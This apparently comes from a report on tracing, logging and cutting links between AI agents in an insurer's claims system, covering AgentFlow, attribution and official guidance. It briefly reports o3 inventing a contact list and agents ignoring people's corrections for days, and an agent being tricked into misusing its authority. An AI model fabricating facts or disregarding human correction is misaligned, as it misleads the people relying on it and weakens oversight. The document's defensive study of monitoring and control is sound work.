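When a wrong payment gets past every check, the insurer has to find the link that carried the mistake and close it before it affects other claims. How hard that is depends on the style of link. The comparison below is based on judgement rather than measurement, and assumes that one organisation runs all the agents and hasn't added special monitoring tools.

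| Question | Direct integration | API call | Shared context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link appear in the design? | Yes, though not everything it carries | Yes | Often not |
| Does it leave a log? | Yes for text, if the program saves it; not a readable one for caches | Yes, usually on both sides | Sometimes for writing, rarely for reading |
| Does the log lead to one agent and its principal? | To the principal, but often not to one agent | To the caller and its principal, but not always to whoever prompted the call | Often to neither |
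| Can the organisation cut it and keep the system running? | Yes for most sub-agents, rarely for shared state or a shared model call | Usually | It can block access, but copies remain |

### Finding links in the design

An API call is the easiest link to find, because someone had to configure an address and obtain a credential. Direct integration is also visible, because a programmer wrote the handoff or the command that starts a sub-agent. However, the code doesn't show which parts of a transcript the next agent will rely on. With shared context, the agents may just have permission to use the same folder, and neither agent's configuration mentions the other.

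Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, describe a tool that can find some of these undeclared links by static analysis, which means examining a program's source code without running it. AgentFlow works roughly as follows:

1. It recognises the commands that five popular toolkits provide for creating agents, tools, memories and handoffs.
2. It works out which names in the code refer to the same object.
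3. It draws a graph of the agents and everything attached to them. Some edges show what an agent can start, and others show where information can flow.
4. Whenever one agent writes to an object that another reads, it adds a path from the writer, through the object, to the reader.

In the paper's main example, a research agent can search the web and an operations agent can send email. The code declares a handoff between them. The agents also share a stored session, which appears only as one setting in the command that starts the run.

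AgentFlow can't predict what a model will do on a given run, so it reports every path that the program allows. If five of the insurer's agents can read and write the same claim object, it draws 20 paths from one agent to another, even if the payment agent uses only the policy number. Someone then has to review the list and dismiss the false paths, but over-reporting makes sense in a search for hidden links because a reviewer can't examine a path that the tool left out.

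AgentFlow analysed 59 of 60 sampled programs and found a median of 17 components and 28 connections per program. Of two earlier tools, Agent-Wiz found a median of 4 components and 0 connections, and Agentic Radar, which failed on 29 of the programs, found 2.5 and 2. These counts don't show whether the connections are real.

In the main accuracy test, AgentFlow had a different task, which was to find text in a prompt that could influence a powerful tool, such as one that sends email or runs commands. It flagged 238 of 5,399 public programs. Wang and colleagues checked 100 of its reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path was real, but AgentFlow had overrated the danger of the tool at the end of it. They also checked 100 unflagged agents that had powerful tools, and found that AgentFlow had missed a risk in 9.

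These figures suggest that AgentFlow usually gets paths right, but they don't measure its accuracy on links through shared memory. In the 59 programs, it found 738 agents and only 39 memory objects. Either few of these programs use memory objects, or they keep their shared material in places AgentFlow doesn't analyze.

It handles only Python programs built with the five toolkits, and it is less reliable when programmers write their own code to connect agents or attach tools while the program runs. It does not cover finished products such as Claude Code. Because it works from source code, it would probably also miss infrastructure outside the program, such as a network, a login that several agents use, or the package cache in the OpenAI incident. A live test, such as Wu and colleagues' attempts to retrieve planted text from another container, is better for those and requires no access to the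 agents' code.

An inventory of components is a poor substitute for either method. On a sample of 100 programs, one inventory tool listed 3,615 items but no connections between them. From such a list, the insurer would learn that it has a case file and a payment agent, but not that the agent reads the file.

### What each link leaves in the logs

API calls are the easiest to log because each has a sender, a time and a definite result, and a gateway can record them all in one place. For agents in one program, Reid and colleagues recommend logging the full chain of actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires this logging.

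They also suggest recording what each agent inferred from the material it received. If the intake agent's log contained "read the repair cost as €8,400" next to the invoice, an employee could quickly spot the mistake. An agent's stated reasoning doesn't always match what determined its action, so investigators can use this record as a lead but not as proof.

Shared context usually leaves the least complete record. A file system may store who last changed a file, but often not who read it, and almost never which passages reached an agent's context window. In the AI Village case, o3 invented its list of 93 contacts and then asked another agent to look the list up. That agent created an empty file named like an exported mailing list, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told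 them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues argue that a record of who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real export.

The harness is probably the best place to log what each agent reads, because it loads the text into the agent's context window. If it records the source, version and time of everything it loads, the insurer gets one record that covers files, memory and group chats. After discovering the misread invoice, staff could list every run that had loaded Monday's note. The record would show only that an agent had the note, so staff would have to rerun the agent with a corrected note to establish whether the note changed its action.

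More logging also gives people more than they can read. Reid and colleagues propose a sensible test of whether the logs are useful, in which reviewers reconstruct what happened and why in a sample of finished jobs, and someone measures how accurate they are and how long they take. The insurer could include a few claims with planted errors, so that it knows the right answer in advance.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and its principal

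Finding the agent that caused a failure is a separate problem from finding the person or organisation that answers for it. Reid and colleagues trace the first problem to what they call distributed multi-agent state. The information needed to reconstruct a decision is split across the contexts of several agents, and no single record holds all of it. An investigation can then fail for three reasons:

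- The record has gaps.
- The record is complete, but nobody can tell which step was decisive.
- No step was decisive, because the harm came from a combination of reasonable actions.

Better records help with the first two. As an example of the third, suppose three of the insurer's agents each in turn add a 10% margin to an uncertain repair cost. The insurer then pays about €1,118 for an €840 repair, although every agent followed its rules. Reid and colleagues say one can attribute such an outcome only to the participating agents as a group. They therefore recommend deciding in advance who is accountable, such as the system's owner or the person who approves payments. This settles who must fix the problem, even if nobody can tell which agent caused it.

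Direct integration makes it easy to identify the principal, because one organisation usually runs the whole program. It is harder to identify which agent made a mistake. If one model call chooses actions for several robots, there may be no separate agent to blame. When a full transcript passes along a chain, each agent has had a chance to adopt or correct the mistake.

An API call identifies the caller and the request, so the bank can prove that the intake agent requested €8,400. But an agent that was tricked into misusing its authority, known as a confused deputy, can still appear to be at fault.

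Shared context is the hardest link to trace because investigators must identify both who wrote a note and who read it, and later summaries may have dropped the writer's name. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the information agents keep between tasks, describes a study in which a memory kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source. Agents using it became confident and impossible to correct, which was worse than having no memory. When the source was saved first, the problem went away. Linking every figure in the case file to the original invoice would therefore help agents as well as investigators.

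The trail can also stop at an agent without reaching its principal. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this happens: several people's agents act through one shared login, an agent serves several people without recording who asked for each task, or the organisation never linked the agent to an owner. They consider all three fixable with existing identity systems. Each running copy of an agent should also have its own identifier. If 50 copies of the intake agent are running, a log entry with only the name "intake agent" doesn't identify which copy acted.

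### Cutting a link while the system runs

The insurer can cut an API link by revoking a credential or blocking an address. Claims will then wait in a queue, but the intake agent can keep processing new ones. But the change has to reach agents already in the middle of a task. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer can't reverse the deal alone, because the seller is already acting on it.

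Under direct integration, a main agent can often keep working without one of its sub-agents. Agents that edit the same state object are harder to separate, because removing one may leave the others without an input they need. If one model call controls a group of robots, stopping that call stops them all.

Blocking access to shared context is easier than removing a fact that an agent has already written there, because the fact may also exist in summaries, search indexes, saved prompts and other agents' notes. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark that tested whether memory systems, when one fact changes, also update the facts that depend on it. Scores were 3% on one kind of task and 1% on another. One proposed remedy withdraws everything derived from a deleted entry and restores only what passes a fresh check. This requires a record of what each item was derived from, which summarizing often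 destroys.

Removing the shared store is more thorough, but it may also remove something the agents need. A package service, for example, supplies software as well as a place for notes. The insurer could give each agent its own copy of the service before switching off the shared one, which would cut the link while letting the agents keep using what the service provides.

Rolling the whole system back to an earlier state can also cause a double payment, as a lost reply can. A restarted agent may word its request slightly differently, and the bank may then treat it as new. The insurer should keep its record of irreversible actions outside the state it restores, and check that record before repeating anything.

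Research has paid little attention to these problems. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 88 dealt with auditing and only 27 with any form of rollback. They describe the collection as a scoped map of the field, not a census, so the counts are rough. But the shortage persisted after they searched specifically for work on governance.

### Who can act when several organisations are involved

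So far the insurer could change anything it found. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation is in charge of every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept the same rules and share some infrastructure. In open environments, no central authority exists. For each of the three styles of link, who has the power to act depends on the tier.

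| Tier | Direct integration | API call | Shared context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, if it knows about the link |
| Several under agreed rules | Each organisation, inside its own program | Either side can refuse; the agreement sets schemas and settles disputes | Mainly whoever operates the shared store or marketplace |
| Open environment | Each organisation, inside its own program | Either side can refuse, but may not know who is calling | Each organisation can restrict its own agents; often nobody controls the whole |

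A system can change tier even if its code stays the same. The insurer might build a claims service for human customers and assume that it controls every agent involved. If a customer then sends a personal agent to file a claim, the system includes an agent that the insurer doesn't govern.

#### Substrate coupling

Reid and colleagues use "substrate" for the medium through which agents interact, such as a network, a file system or a marketplace. They use "substrate coupling" for indirect links, in which agents affect each other through a shared environment or one agent's output becomes another's input.

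The category is wider than shared context because it includes prices and limited resources as well as text. Suppose many customers use agents to find the cheapest insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly and suddenly gets many new customers. It then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next insurer, which does the same. The agents have not sent each other any messages, and no insurer can see the full pattern. The marketplace operator is in the best position to intervene, for example by delaying switches or pausing them automatically when too many happen at once.

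The report for the Australian government lists substrate coupling as a risk that becomes important once several organisations are involved, but a single organisation can also be exposed to it. The same report illustrates failures under singular governance with a case from AI Village, in which an empty file linked agents through a shared environment.

#### Tracing a failure across organisations

When the insurer and the bank investigate a wrong payment together, each has records of its own agent but not of the other's. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Joining the records takes a shared system of identities and a log that neither side can secretly alter. Each company also signs its own entries cryptographically so that it can't later disown them, though a signature doesn't prove that an entry is true.

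Two companies could arrange some of this easily. They could put the same claim number in both logs, agree how long to keep the logs, and name the people who will exchange them after an incident. A waiting period before large payments become final would give those people time to act.

Technical standards for agent identities exist, but in open environments no widely trusted body issues identities to all agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, which security researchers could link to only about 17,000 people. An investigator who identifies an account on such a network may still have difficulty finding the person behind it.

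Halting a failure is just as difficult there. If faulty material spreads through several public registries, no single operator can stop it, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting everyone else's service. The insurer can still limit its own exposure by treating whatever its agents read as untrusted, restricting which services they contact, and capping how much they can spend or do in an hour.

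### What control costs

Separate stores make links easier to cut and reduce contamination. Ding and colleagues cite research in which harmful content spread more readily through shared memory than through independent memories. But agents with separate stores also lose useful information, as in Gupta and colleagues' scenarios. The insurer's fraud agent, for example, might recognise a suspicious garage that the payment agent has no record of.

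More sharing doesn't always produce more useful knowledge, though. In another study in the survey, a model repeatedly condensed an agent's experience into text. This memory helped at first, but eventually the agent performed worse than one with no memory. Some of the knowledge an organisation loses by separating its stores may therefore not be worth keeping.

One compromise is a shared library that agents can read but only people can change. For example, the fraud team could add the suspicious garage after checking the evidence. Agents then can't pass information directly to each other through the library, but new knowledge is added only as fast as people can review it.

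Strict schemas involve a similar trade-off. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain text, without a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. With a form that requires both fields, the booking agent detects that they are empty and asks for the missing details. A fixed form also gives the company an obvious place to attach logs and automatic checks.

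Forms have no room for information their designers didn't expect. If the intake agent notices that the number plate in the photographs doesn't match the one in the policy, it has nowhere to report this in a payment request with six fields. The insurer could add a free-text field for anything unusual and send its contents to a person instead of the payment agent. This keeps the payment predictable but gives staff more work.

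Reid and colleagues found that companies dealing with the public often accept less flexibility and give their agents narrow jobs. Part of the reason is that risk assessors are reluctant to approve a system whose possible actions they can't list. Narrow jobs rule out some of the open-ended work people want agents for.

### What official guidance of 2026 asks for

Governments had begun to publish guidance on agents by 2026, and most of what bears on links between agents concerns identity and the movement of data. Reid and colleagues cite Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in January, in support of three measures:

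- Organisations should manage agents as identities in their existing access systems, instead of letting them borrow an employee's login.
- Software should tag data with its origin and carry the tag through each handoff, so that investigators can find the source of a compromise.
- Organisations that exchange data should map what crosses the boundaries between them, and check it against their legal and contractual duties.

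Reid and colleagues also recommend *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, for guidance on governing individual agents. Their own report sets out options and leaves each organisation to choose among them according to the stakes. They note that its publication doesn't commit the Australian government to a course of action.

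The three measures fit some styles of link better than others. Separate identities help most with API calls, where every request already carries a credential. Origin tags are more useful for shared context, if they survive when an agent summarises or copies the material. The map covers data that organisations intend to exchange, so it would leave out a temporary folder or package cache that nobody thought of as a link. The insurer would have to look for those itself, by scanning its programs and planting test text to see where it turns up.
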